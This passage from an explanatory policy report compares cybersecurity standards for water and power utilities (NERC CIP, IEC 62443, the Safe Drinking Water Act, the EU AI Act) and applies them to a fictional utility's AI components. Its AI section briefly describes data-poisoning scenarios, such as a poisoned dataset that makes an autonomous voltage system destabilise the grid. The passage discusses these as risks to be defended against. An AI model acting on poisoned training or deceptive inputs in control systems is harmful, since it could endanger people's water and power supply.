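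FERC accepted that waiting for approvals had delayed security work. But it objected that neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions companies were taking, beyond those found in audits. It therefore ordered NERC to set clear criteria, collect a report on each exception and send FERC an annual analysis of anonymised data. The analysis must include at least the number of exceptions, a breakdown by requirement, and a discussion of the types of equipment and alternative measures involved. The revised standards become mandatory around July 2028, at the start of the first quarter that falls 24 months after the order takes effect. Companies can opt in earlier.

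A second order from March 2026 covers low-impact systems. These systems are subject to few requirements because each can do little damage alone, but an attacker who took over many at once could do much more. FERC (2026) approved an updated standard, CIP-003-11, which requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and similar information in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or from low-impact systems that outside networks can reach.

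Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that this was not enough. Haddad objected that detecting an intruder does little good if nothing obliges the company to respond. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for response and rules to stop an intruder from moving from a weak system to an important one. FERC answered that companies must already have incident response plans for low-impact systems, and it encouraged NERC to include response times in future guidance. This only partly answers Haddad's objection, because a plan without a deadline could still allow a slow response. NERC is separately reviewing its standards against newer risks, including AI.

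The existing CIP standards assume that a company owns and controls its critical computers, but a company that uses cloud services often doesn't. NERC is considering a parallel "100 series" that would set security objectives, such as limiting access to those who need it, and let the company choose the controls. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a company could choose either series for each system, but not both for the same asset. The proposal is at an early stage, and NERC aims to finish it by the end of 2027.

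Objectives are easier to apply to new technology than prescribed settings, but harder to audit, because the company and the auditor can disagree about whether an objective has been met. If part of the evidence belongs to a cloud provider, the company also needs a contract that requires the provider to hand it over. Morgan Lewis warns that auditors on site may want a vendor's documents overnight, and that a company that cannot demonstrate compliance will often be found non-compliant.

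### IEC 62443 and the strength of the attacker

The CIP standards grade a system by the harm it could cause, while IEC 62443 uses four security levels to grade protection by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, such as a contractor changing a setting on the wrong screen. Level 2 protects against a deliberate attacker with simple means, general skills and few resources. Level 3 protects against an attacker who knows control systems and has moderate resources. Level 4 protects against an attacker with the same kind of skill but with extensive resources and high motivation, as a state-backed team might have.

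Each level adds to the login requirements of the one below it, for example. At Level 1, the system must identify and authenticate its human users. Level 2 requires a unique identity for each person, so operators cannot share an account. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token, for anyone who connects through an untrusted network, and Level 4 extends this to every network.

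These levels resemble the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, but they have no failure rates, so nobody can use them to calculate how likely a Level 2 system is to survive a year of attacks.

A utility applies the levels to zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. The utility sets a target level for each zone using the risk procedure in Part 3-2 of the series. The capability level is what the equipment can provide when staff configure it properly. The achieved level is what the installed system provides in practice.

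A zone can have a different security level for each of seven foundational requirements. The table gives invented levels for the fictional utility's dosing zone, which contains the PLC for the chlorine pumps and the network around it.

| Foundational requirement | Question for the dosing zone | Target | Capability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Who is logging in? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
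| Use control | What may that person change? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System integrity | Has anyone altered the program or the messages? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data confidentiality | Who can read the data? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | Which networks can reach the zone? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Timely response to events | Would staff notice an attack and act? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resource availability | Does dosing continue during an attack? | 2 | 2 | 2 |

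The zone misses three of its seven targets. Operators share one password although the PLC supports separate accounts, and nobody reviews the equipment's logs. The utility can fix both problems by changing settings and working habits. To close the third gap, in restricted data flow, it has to buy equipment or find another countermeasure, because Level 2 calls for physically separate control and office networks, which its single switch cannot provide. A single average score for the zone would not have shown this difference between the gaps.

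Independent bodies certify products and suppliers' development processes against parts of IEC 62443. A product certificate covers the security level the product can support. If the utility bought a PLC with a Level 2 certificate but its operators kept sharing a password, the achieved level for authentication would still be 1.

### Frameworks and guidance

Most utilities also use documents that nobody enforces. The NIST guide to OT security, SP 800-82, adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls for federal computer systems. It has separate selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact OT systems. The guide is detailed enough for an engineer to work from, but a small utility would struggle to carry out all of it.

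The NIST Cybersecurity Framework divides security into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A utility describes its current and desired practice under each, then works on the differences. The framework helps managers see, for example, that they have spent heavily on protection and nothing on recovery, but it sets no minimum. CISA's Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals come closer to a minimum, with a short list of basic practices that CISA selected for their effect on common attacks, such as changing default passwords and keeping exposed controllers off the public internet.

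The American Water Works Association (AWWA) publishes risk-management guidance and an online assessment tool for waterworks. A utility answers questions about how it uses technology, such as whether staff or vendors can log in remotely, and receives a prioritized list of controls. Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director, says in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely on contractors. For these utilities, an ordered list of twenty tasks is probably more useful than a complete catalogue of controls.

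### Section 1433 and the sanitary surveys

The main federal duty for US waterworks comes from section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act. It applies to community water systems (those that serve the same residences all year) that supply more than 3,300 people. Each must assess the risks to its supply from attackers and natural hazards and prepare an emergency response plan. The assessment must cover the security of electronic and automated systems. The utility must review the assessment and the plan every five years and certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done so.

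The law requires a utility to assess its computers but does not specify how secure they must be, and it relies on utilities to certify their own compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), EPA reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the section. Inspected systems may be worse than average, since inspectors have reasons for choosing which ones to visit, but the figure is still high given that compliance consists largely of writing two documents.

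The population threshold makes the assessments and plans voluntary for community water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer. These are about 81% of community water systems, but together they supply only 7% of the population that community water systems serve.

EPA tried to go further in March 2023 with a memorandum that interpreted existing law as requiring states to evaluate the cybersecurity of OT during sanitary surveys. States already carry out these on-site inspections of a waterworks' equipment and operation, usually every three years, so the change would not have needed new legislation. Challengers argued in court that EPA had skipped the required rulemaking procedure and exceeded its powers under the act. EPA withdrew the memorandum in October 2023. The dispute was about legal authority as well as cost, and a new statute could settle the question of authority without addressing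 cost.

### Proposals after the attacks of July 2026

In late July 2026, attackers reached the control equipment of water systems in several states. Published counts differ because they measure different things. According to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026), a consultant's comparison of the proposed laws, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, Minnesota counted more than 30 affected community systems on 26 and 27 July, and CISA observed more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during the month. These figures can't be added because an exposed system may not have been breached. Some experts linked the attacks to Iran, but the FBI and EPA did not name an attacker in their joint announcement.

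*‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes how attackers shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well in Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people. The known effects were limited. Officials asked residents to save water until staff restored the system some hours later. Braham is below the section 1433 threshold, so the existing law did not require it to assess this risk.

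Two bills take opposite approaches to setting security standards. The U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, introduced by Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar on 7 August, would have EPA set baseline cybersecurity standards for public water systems of every size, which EPA could vary by a system's capacity or risk. States with enough expertise would enforce the standards and inspect a representative sample of systems each year, and EPA would do both in other states. Larger systems would also have to submit the cybersecurity parts of their section 1433 documents, including a schedule for adopting countermeasures, and the state could reject them.

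The older bill, *H.R. 2594* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization, modelled on NERC, to develop the requirements. The industry would largely run it, and EPA would approve and oversee its work, as FERC does for power. Ampyx Cyber reports that neither bill had advanced by 28 August. In TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*, Dahvid Schloss of the security company Suzu Labs counts nine related bills in two Congresses and expects the newer bill to fail as well.

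Other measures would provide help or information without setting a security standard. The Senate's Water Resources Development Act cleared committee before the attacks. It would add cybersecurity to several existing water programmes, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). A federal rule on reporting cyber incidents reached its last major review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). As proposed in 2024, the rule would give the critical-infrastructure operators it covers 72 hours to report an incident.

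### Who should write the rules for water

The argument for federal rules is that the July attacks were easy, and that utilities would have acted on advice by now if advice were enough. Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, told Willson that the missing protections were basic controls the industry had known about for decades. WaterWorld's *Whitehouse warns of growing cyber threats to U.S. water systems* (2026) cites an EPA survey in which fewer than a quarter of water and wastewater utilities assessed their cyber risks every year.

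Opponents reply that a rule does not create the staff to carry it out. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee responsible, said after the attacks that utilities lack capacity and that the solution is more resources. The violations of section 1433 support both sides, since they show that utilities neglect a duty when nobody checks and that many cannot manage the duties they have. The bill would address the lack of capacity by setting different standards for different systems, according to Senator Schiff's office's *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (2026), and by adding $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA’s Cyber Authority Over Water Systems*. Nobody can know whether this is enough until EPA writes the standards, because they will determine how much work the money has to cover.

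The Congressional Research Service also reports that some people doubt whether water-system experts at EPA and in the states have expertise in cybersecurity. It adds that an agency that collects thousands of vulnerability assessments becomes a target for attackers. The Schiff bill would exempt the assessments from public disclosure and restrict who may see them, but these rules would not prevent theft.

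AWWA, the largest water association, prefers that an industry-led body write the security requirements. In its letter to Congress after the attacks, AWWA (2026) asked for sensible regulation that allows for the variety of water systems, and it supported H.R. 2594. It therefore accepts minimum requirements and disagrees with the Schiff bill mainly about who writes them. People who run waterworks know which controls would interrupt disinfection, and a utility may accept a rule more readily from its peers. The risk is that the body's members write rules they already meet, which EPA's approval is meant to prevent.

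The power sector's record suggests that such a body would also be slow. A NERC report recommended better protection for low-impact systems in October 2022. NERC submitted the resulting standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026, nearly three and a half years after the report. An EPA rulemaking might take as long, particularly if someone challenged it in court.

Water systems may also differ too much from the power grid to copy its institutions. The grid is interconnected, so one company's weak security can cause a blackout in another state. Most water systems are not interconnected, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a disruption would normally stay within one community, although some communities contain millions of people. This weakens one reason for national rules. A different reason emerged in July 2026: attackers could exploit the same weakness in many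 unconnected systems within days. FERC used similar reasoning when it tightened the rules for low-impact power systems.

For now, US water systems rely on voluntary adoption. The Water Watch Center, set up by the volunteer project DEF CON Franklin and the National Rural Water Association, offers small systems monitoring by security companies. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports its reach in November. Texas and the White House began a separate scheme in August that gives participating utilities free assessments and repairs. These programmes can start without legislation, and they supply the labour that small systems lack. But utilities have to volunteer, and those that have never thought about their exposed PLCs are the least likely to do so.

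*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) combines the approaches, with stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for smaller ones. The distribution of customers favours some division by size. Fewer than 10% of community systems serve 10,000 people or more, but those systems supply 84% of customers. A rule for them would therefore cover most people but few of the utilities least able to comply, and it would not have covered Braham.

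### The EU and the UK

The EU's NIS2 directive, which each member state writes into national law, sets binding rules for energy, drinking water and wastewater. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations. They must manage their risks, secure their supply chains and plan for recovery, among other measures, and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. NIS2 specifies few settings, so a utility may use IEC 62443 to work out what the directive's general duties mean for a pump controller.

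The Cyber Assessment Framework, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out outcomes for an organisation to achieve, such as controlling who can access essential systems. An assessor judges whether the organisation has achieved each outcome, using published indicators of good and bad practice as a guide. The framework is not a law, but regulators use it to assess operators covered by the UK's network security regulations. Those regulations generally apply to drinking water suppliers that serve 200,000 or more people.

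The hypothetical utility, with 60,000 customers and $20 million in revenue, would probably be subject to NIS2 in the EU and fall below the usual threshold in the UK. In the US, it has to assess its risks but does not have to meet a particular level of security.

### Whether compliance reduces incidents

There is little evidence that complying with any of these standards prevents attacks, partly because incidents are hard to count. State and local water systems have been exempt from federal incident reporting, and the conflicting totals for July 2026 show how little anyone can reconstruct afterwards. Without reliable counts, researchers cannot compare incident rates at utilities that comply and utilities that do not.

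In the power sector, the standards cover nearly everyone on the bulk electric system, so there is no similar group without them for comparison. Serious events are also too rare to reveal a trend. FERC approved the first CIP standards in 2008. Even if the grid had gone the next 18 years without a blackout caused by a cyberattack, the 3/T bound would only show, with 95% confidence, that such blackouts occur less than once every six years on average. An 18-year period without such a blackout before the standards would give the same bound.

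In 2024, EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 water systems serving 50,000 people or more and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, or about 9%. All 1,062 were large enough for section 1433 to apply, so systems can have serious weaknesses even when the law requires them to assess their risks. The findings do not show how many weaknesses there would have been without that requirement, or whether any of the vulnerabilities led to an incident.

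The better evidence concerns individual controls. Federal notices about July 2026 described PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet. A utility that had taken its PLCs off the internet would have closed that route, whether it was following CISA's goals, IEC 62443 or no standard. Paperwork can even delay security measures, and FERC found that approvals for exceptions had done so. A utility with few staff should therefore put the basic controls in place before it spends much on documenting its conformity.

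### A choice for the invented utility

Section 1433 is the only one of these standards that binds the utility. The CIP standards do not apply because the utility owns no part of the bulk electric system. Its next certification could be several years away, and section 1433 does not require a new review when the utility installs a model such as component B. Reviewing the assessment at installation would still be sensible.

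The utility classifies the dosing and pumping controllers as its most important assets, because misuse could make the water unsafe or stop the supply. The SCADA server comes next, since it can command those controllers, followed by the historian and then the business network where component C runs. Level 2 is a reasonable general target for the control zones. It is meant to withstand simple attacks like those in July, and Level 3 would take money and skills that the utility probably doesn't have. A utility supplying a major military base might decide differently.

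The utility starts with the controls in CISA's performance goals and those at the top of the list from AWWA's tool. It uses IEC 62443 mainly when it buys equipment, by requiring Level 2 capability in the contract, and consults SP 800-82 when an engineer needs detail. It also adopts two practices from the CIP standards, the configuration baseline and a vulnerability assessment every 15 months, without the rest of the CIP paperwork.

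As evidence, the utility keeps the signed section 1433 certification, the baseline records, the assessment reports and the suppliers' certificates. It also records the date someone checked from outside the network that no PLC was reachable over the internet.

The grid operator that relies on the load forecast has less choice because it must follow the CIP standards. Its main control center is probably high-impact, so the standards already set the classes and the schedule of duties. The operator still has to decide whether the computers that run the forecast meet the 15-minute test and record its reasons, because an auditor may ask for them years later.

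## How security standards apply to AI components

The CIP standards apply to devices, and a machine-learning model is not a device. NERC's glossary defines a Cyber Asset as a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data. The grid operator in the worked example therefore classifies the server that runs its load forecast and treats the model as part of that server. The model still determines the server's classification, because a server is a BES Cyber Asset only if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, impair equipment that the grid relies on.

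### Applying the 15-minute test to a model

Loss and misuse are about equally serious for a generator's controller, but misuse is usually much worse for a model that advises people. If a model's forecast disappears, staff notice and use an older one, but nobody notices if an attacker lowers the forecast by 5% and it still looks normal. The operator should therefore base its answer on a forecast that is wrong but believable.

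Staff might use the forecast at 2 p.m. to decide which generators to have running at 6 p.m. A false forecast could then leave the grid short of power, but only four hours later, so the server probably falls outside the definition. If dispatch software instead reads the next five-minute step of the same forecast and automatically sends instructions to generators, a false value changes their output within minutes, and the server meets the definition. A forecast in five-minute steps, like ERCOT's, could serve either purpose, so the operator has to classify the use as well as the model.

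A model that writes setpoints is an easier case. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) includes a hypothetical attack in which a poisoned dataset makes an autonomous voltage system move the tap changers of several transformers back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. The test's 15 minutes start when the device operates incorrectly, even if the attacker poisoned the data months earlier. If the transformers belong to the bulk electric system, the server that controls them is a BES Cyber Asset.

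A language-model assistant in the control room is the hardest of the three to classify. If it can send SCADA commands, its server clearly qualifies. If it only answers questions, its classification depends on what staff do with the answers. The definition doesn't exempt devices that act through people, and alarm displays can qualify because operators respond to them within minutes. An operator who asks the assistant which line to open during an emergency is relying on it in the same way. To keep the assistant outside the definition, a company would have to forbid this use and be able to prove that staff comply.

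Because the impact rating depends on the facility, the same setpoint model could be medium-impact at a 1,500-megawatt power plant and low-impact at a small one, although its weaknesses would be identical.

The test works well for sudden failures but misses slow ones. An attacker who biased a day-ahead forecast slightly every day could waste fuel and reduce reserves for months without affecting any equipment within 15 minutes. Planning is one of the most common uses of AI in power companies, so the standards may never apply to many of their models.

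### Where the existing duties fit badly

When a server does qualify, the operator has to apply duties written for conventional software. For example, if the operator retrains the forecasting model on last summer's data, the file of stored numbers called the weights will change, but the program that runs the model will keep its version number. A configuration baseline doesn't normally list the weights, so it would show no change even though the model may now give a different forecast for every input.

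The operator can record a cryptographic hash of the model's weights. This is a short code computed from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The operator would also need to record the training data and the program that prepares readings for the model. For a language-model assistant, the record should include the standing instructions and the list of tools. A hash doesn't show how a model's behaviour has changed, so the operator should also keep a fixed set of test inputs and the approved version's outputs for them.

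Even a hash check fails for a model that keeps learning in service. The model's hash changes with every update, so a check every 35 days for unauthorised changes would always find a difference but could not distinguish a poisoned update from a normal one.

Retraining needs approval only if the operator includes the model's weights in the baseline. The operator must then authorise each new version and check that it has not weakened the device's security. Including the weights is safer, because approval is the last opportunity to compare a possibly poisoned model with the previous one. But people who must approve a new version every week may stop looking closely. Order 919 lets companies manage changes without a fixed baseline. An operator might therefore approve a retraining procedure once, with a limit on how much the model's outputs for the test inputs may change, although an auditor might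 not accept this reading of the order.

Some AI outputs are themselves configuration changes. Changing a setpoint is routine operation, but a component that rewrites a PLC's program changes that PLC's baseline configuration each time. For AI that updates control logic, CISA and its partners recommend safety thresholds and points at which a person has to intervene.

The word "patch" is equally hard to apply to AI components. A fix for the code library that does the model's arithmetic is an ordinary security patch, and the 35-day schedule suits it. Retraining a model to correct drift is maintenance. A new version of a model that its supplier describes as harder to trick falls between the two. It has a security purpose, but the supplier cannot point to a corrected line of code, and the new version may have weaknesses that the old one lacked.

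If an operator wants its assistant to complete 300 independent trials without a failure before installing an update, and reviewers can judge ten a day, testing takes 30 of the 35 days allowed for installation. Instead of installing the update by the deadline, the operator could write a dated plan for reducing the risk. Such plans may become the usual response for models, since a supplier can learn that a model is easy to deceive long before anyone knows how to fix it.

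Another problem is explaining a model's decisions to auditors. An article in Utility Dive considers an auditor who asks why an AI security tool flagged one event and ignored another. Answering "The model determined it" would invite an audit finding. If the company runs a deterministic model on its own server and has saved the weights and inputs, it can at least rerun the case and get the same output, which proves what the model did but does not explain why.

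A company that rents a model in the cloud may be unable to rerun the version that made a decision, because the supplier can retire it. CISA and its partners recommend logging the time, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from those of people and other machines. They also recommend that cloud contracts cover security responsibilities, incident response and audits. A contract could require the supplier to keep old versions for as long as an auditor might ask about them, but a small utility has little power to insist on this.

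### AI in NERC's roadmap

NERC has considered whether AI justifies changes to the CIP standards, and for now it has other priorities. Its staff surveyed the industry in July 2025 about 34 security risks, and *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports 88 responses. In the published ranking of 21 risks from the survey, supply-chain attacks came first, ransomware second, and attacks on AI tools 18th. NERC staff then scored the 22 risks they considered most serious and placed attacks on AI tools 21st.

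The survey is weak evidence because the results were close together and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks to rank. NERC's scores are more informative because the published figures show why AI ranked so low.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Existing mitigation | Computed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient security of low-impact systems | 3.75 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 7.4 |
| Attacks on AI tools | 2.25 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 4.5 |
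| Regulation that lags behind technology | 1.50 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 3.0 |

These three risks have the same scores for impact and mitigation and differ only in likelihood. NERC expected a successful attack on AI tools to be about as serious as one on low-impact systems, a risk it ranked 12th. The likelihood score is an average of four equally weighted criteria, and two of them, past incidents and known attack methods, will usually be low for a new technology. The low rank is still fairly robust, because with impact and mitigation unchanged, AI would need three more points across the four criteria to rise one place.

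NERC cautions that the scores are better read as high, medium or low than as precise ranks. The scores also reflect a time when few companies had given AI control of anything, so likelihood scores that depend on adoption can quickly become outdated.

The roadmap also lists 16 kinds of improved control, such as stronger logins, network segmentation and vulnerability management, and marks which ones would help against each risk. NERC marked 12 for supply-chain attacks but only one, a focused incident response plan, for attacks on AI tools. This is surprising, because change management and supplier checks ought to make it harder to poison a dataset. Either the team thought that the usual controls do not cover training data, or it spent little time on a low-ranked risk.

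None of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. The recommendation that could affect AI most gives high priority to the cloud project that may produce the "100 series", since NERC lists AI among the main uses of cloud systems in grid operations. According to Buchanan, by July 2026 the project team was meeting in person every month and had opened an informal comment period that ran until 21 August. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, acknowledged that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards.

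### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official advice on AI in OT is the joint guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. The other agencies are the FBI, the National Security Agency's AI security centre, and the national cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Contributors included BP, Australian infrastructure organisations and several companies that sell security products.

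The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and a utility may also apply it to older statistical methods and rule-based automation. It is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements and does not override existing law, so a utility cannot be certified against it or fined for ignoring it.

The advice falls under four principles. The first is to understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and the training staff need. Operators should learn to check an AI output against something independent, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and know what to do if the output is wrong.

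The second principle is to consider whether AI belongs in the process. The agencies want owners to check first whether an established technology would meet the need, and to account for the model's upkeep and the extra equipment exposed to attack. Owners should also find out where their data goes, whether a product needs an internet connection, and who can switch off its AI features.

The guidance illustrates such a business case with a fictional generator project. The company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and it will judge the project by whether downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. The example lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would be more dangerous, but the example sets no limit on how many the model may miss, so a utility that copied it would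 measure the model's benefits more carefully than its harm.

The third principle, on governance and assurance, calls for owners to assign responsibility for the AI, include it in existing security audits and test it away from live equipment first. The fourth is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Owners should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional control. The agencies hold people, not AI, responsible for functional safety.

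The agencies warn that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent a plausible but false answer. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the warning would cover an assistant that decides whether a pump may run without its interlock, but not one that summarises maintenance records. The warning leaves open whether a language model may advise a person who makes the decision, which matters because an operator in a hurry may simply accept the advice.

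The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are broadly written for office IT. They also say it is an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT. Owners therefore have to judge how far the AI standards apply to a plant. The guidance identifies the right questions but gives few numbers or pass marks that a utility and a supplier could use to settle a disagreement.

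### What ETSI and NIST add

Of the AI standards that CISA and its partners list, TS 104 223 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is the most useful for a purchase contract. Published in 2025, it sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models and data. ETSI has since made it a European Standard, EN 304 223, which is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. A companion report, TR 104 128, explains how to meet the requirements, and TR 104 048 covers the security of the data supply chain.

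The ETSI requirements fill some of the gaps in the CIP duties. Developers have to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests, which gives a utility a clear rule for retraining. They should also provide hashes of model components so that customers can check that the files are genuine. But ETSI wrote the requirements for AI systems in general, and they do not cover how a dosing pump should operate while its model is being replaced.

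NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is broad and voluntary, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means describing where a system will work and whom it could harm, and "measure" means testing for those harms. A utility could use the framework to notice that it has never written down who may switch a model off. The framework does not set an acceptable error rate or a level of protection against attackers.

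NIST has been developing more specific documents. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, including predictive models and agents. The overlays would be closer to a checklist that an engineer could follow.

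The most relevant project for utilities is a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note describing what the profile should contain, so utilities have nothing to comply with yet. A utility that signs a long contract now could refer to the ETSI standard and require the supplier to review NIST profiles as they appear.

### The EU AI Act

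Unlike the ETSI and NIST documents, the EU's AI Act (2024) is binding. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, the preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but that the infrastructure can function without. One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

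The preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that searches network traffic for intruders is therefore not a safety component, while a similar model that searches pressure readings for dangerous faults may be one. A supplier could not rely on the exclusion for a product that does both. The utility's general security duties under NIS2 apply either way.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the supplier, must ensure that the system has appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The instructions must state how accurate the system is. Robustness measures can include a backup or a fail-safe plan. Where appropriate, the security measures must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses the system's conformity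 itself. The utility, as the user, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The Act does not quantify "appropriate" and relies on technical standards to define it. It addresses retraining more directly than the CIP standards do. If a provider describes future changes to a learning system in its first conformity assessment, those changes do not count as substantial modifications. Unplanned changes may require a new assessment. A utility that substantially modifies a high-risk model itself can take on the provider's duties, so the contract should specify who retrains the model and within what limits.

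These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws. A European utility that buys a dosing model today could therefore run it for more than a year before the duties apply.

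### Should some uses be forbidden?

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) contains the most specific proposal for a ban. The briefing is based on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, with a working group of control-system suppliers. The International Society of Automation (ISA) hosted the group and published the briefing, but the briefing does not represent ISA's official position.

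The group proposes a "bright line" for generative AI, which includes language models. In the most critical systems, generative AI could advise an operator but never act by itself. A person, whom the briefing calls a command broker, would make each decision. Other kinds of machine learning could act autonomously even in these systems. The briefing matches its three grades of criticality to the high, medium and low ratings in the CIP standards.

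The briefing's argument is based on determinism. In its account, engineers can test conventional machine learning because the same input produces the same output, whereas generative AI can respond differently each time. The group draws on experience with nuclear plants, where digital controllers grew beyond roughly 20,000 lines of code, which some consider the limit for mathematically proving that code is correct. For some very high-impact systems, engineers surrounded the complex device with a simple one that they could test completely.

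That history supports limits around any complex component, including a conventional model, but not a distinction between generative and other AI, because repeatable answers can still be wrong.

In the briefing's second example, a conventional machine-learning model overestimates how much power a charging station can safely draw. An operator accepts advice from his AI assistant, which relies on that forecast, and the overloaded power line disconnects an area from the grid. The bright line would not have prevented this failure, because it allows both machine-learning forecasts and decisions made by a person.

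The line is also less clear than its name suggests. The briefing's table places the line between high and medium criticality, but generative AI needs a human decision-maker at both levels. It may take limited actions by itself only at low criticality. A regulator that copied the table would have to decide which boundary the group meant.

A ban still has practical advantages. An auditor can check whether a language model has permission to open a breaker far more easily than whether its error rate is acceptable. The briefing describes a scenario in which grid operators find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them and eventually let them control breakers. A ban set in advance would make that last step a deliberate decision. The ban would work better if it were based on the commands a component can issue and the harm they could do, regardless of the type of model inside.

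Others think the existing standards are enough. NAES, a company that provides services to power plants, argues that AI should go through the same compliance review as other tools that affect reliability. The reviewer looks at the data the tool relies on, its output, who checks that output, and what happens if the output is wrong. This approach suits most security problems around a model, since a stolen password or an exposed server is just as dangerous whether or not the system uses AI. It also means that a utility with two technical employees doesn't have another standard to read. However, a company can meet every existing requirement, with an authorised change and a complete log, and still install a model that someone has trained to fail.

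A separate AI standard could require tests for that. The ISA group argues that the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest, so clear rules might help adoption as well as security. But the low-impact CIP standard took nearly three and a half years from recommendation to approval, and a detailed AI standard developed at that pace could describe products that are no longer sold. It might also duplicate the ordinary security controls, which AI systems need as much as other systems do.

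The gaps in the existing duties are narrow enough to fix without a full AI standard. A short supplement could require companies to include model weights and instructions in the baseline, repeat a fixed set of tests after retraining, and keep enough records to reconstruct a decision. A separate rule could bar language models from issuing commands that affect physical safety. The case for a full standard would be stronger if many utilities gave models direct control of critical equipment, because the supplement would not establish how reliable those models need to be.

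### Classifying the utility's components

The CIP standards do not apply to the fictional water utility, and the AI Act would apply only if the utility operated in the EU. The table shows how the rules would apply to its components if the utility were covered. The CIP column is based on a hypothetical similar component in the power grid.

| Component | 15-minute test | EU AI Act | ISA group's proposal |
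|---|---|---|---|
| A: anomaly detector | Outside, unless staff rely on its alarms to act within minutes | Possibly high-risk if it warns of dangerous faults | May act autonomously |
| B: setpoint writer | Inside | Arguable, but safer to treat as high-risk | May act autonomously |
| C: language-model assistant | Outside while it only drafts work orders | Probably not high-risk | May draft, with a person deciding |
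| Grid operator's load forecast | Depends on whether dispatch uses it automatically | Uncertain | May act autonomously |

Component A has the least authority, yet it may be the clearest high-risk system under the AI Act, because a monitor that warns of dangerous pressure resembles the example in the preamble. B is harder to classify. It fits the Act's definition of a safety component, since its failure could endanger health through a wrong chlorine dose, but it fits the preamble's description poorly because its purpose is to set doses efficiently rather than to protect anyone. Under the ISA group's proposal, both A and B could act autonomously, although B can do far more damage.

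The utility therefore classifies its components by what they can change. It assigns component B to the dosing zone, with the zone's Level 2 target, and adds B's weights to the configuration baseline. The plant manager must approve each retrained version of B. Component A stays outside the control zones and receives only copies of data, but the utility records which alarms its operators have started to rely on. Component C stays on the business network. It may draft a work order that involves an interlock, but a qualified engineer must decide whether the work is safe before the maintenance supervisor issues the order.

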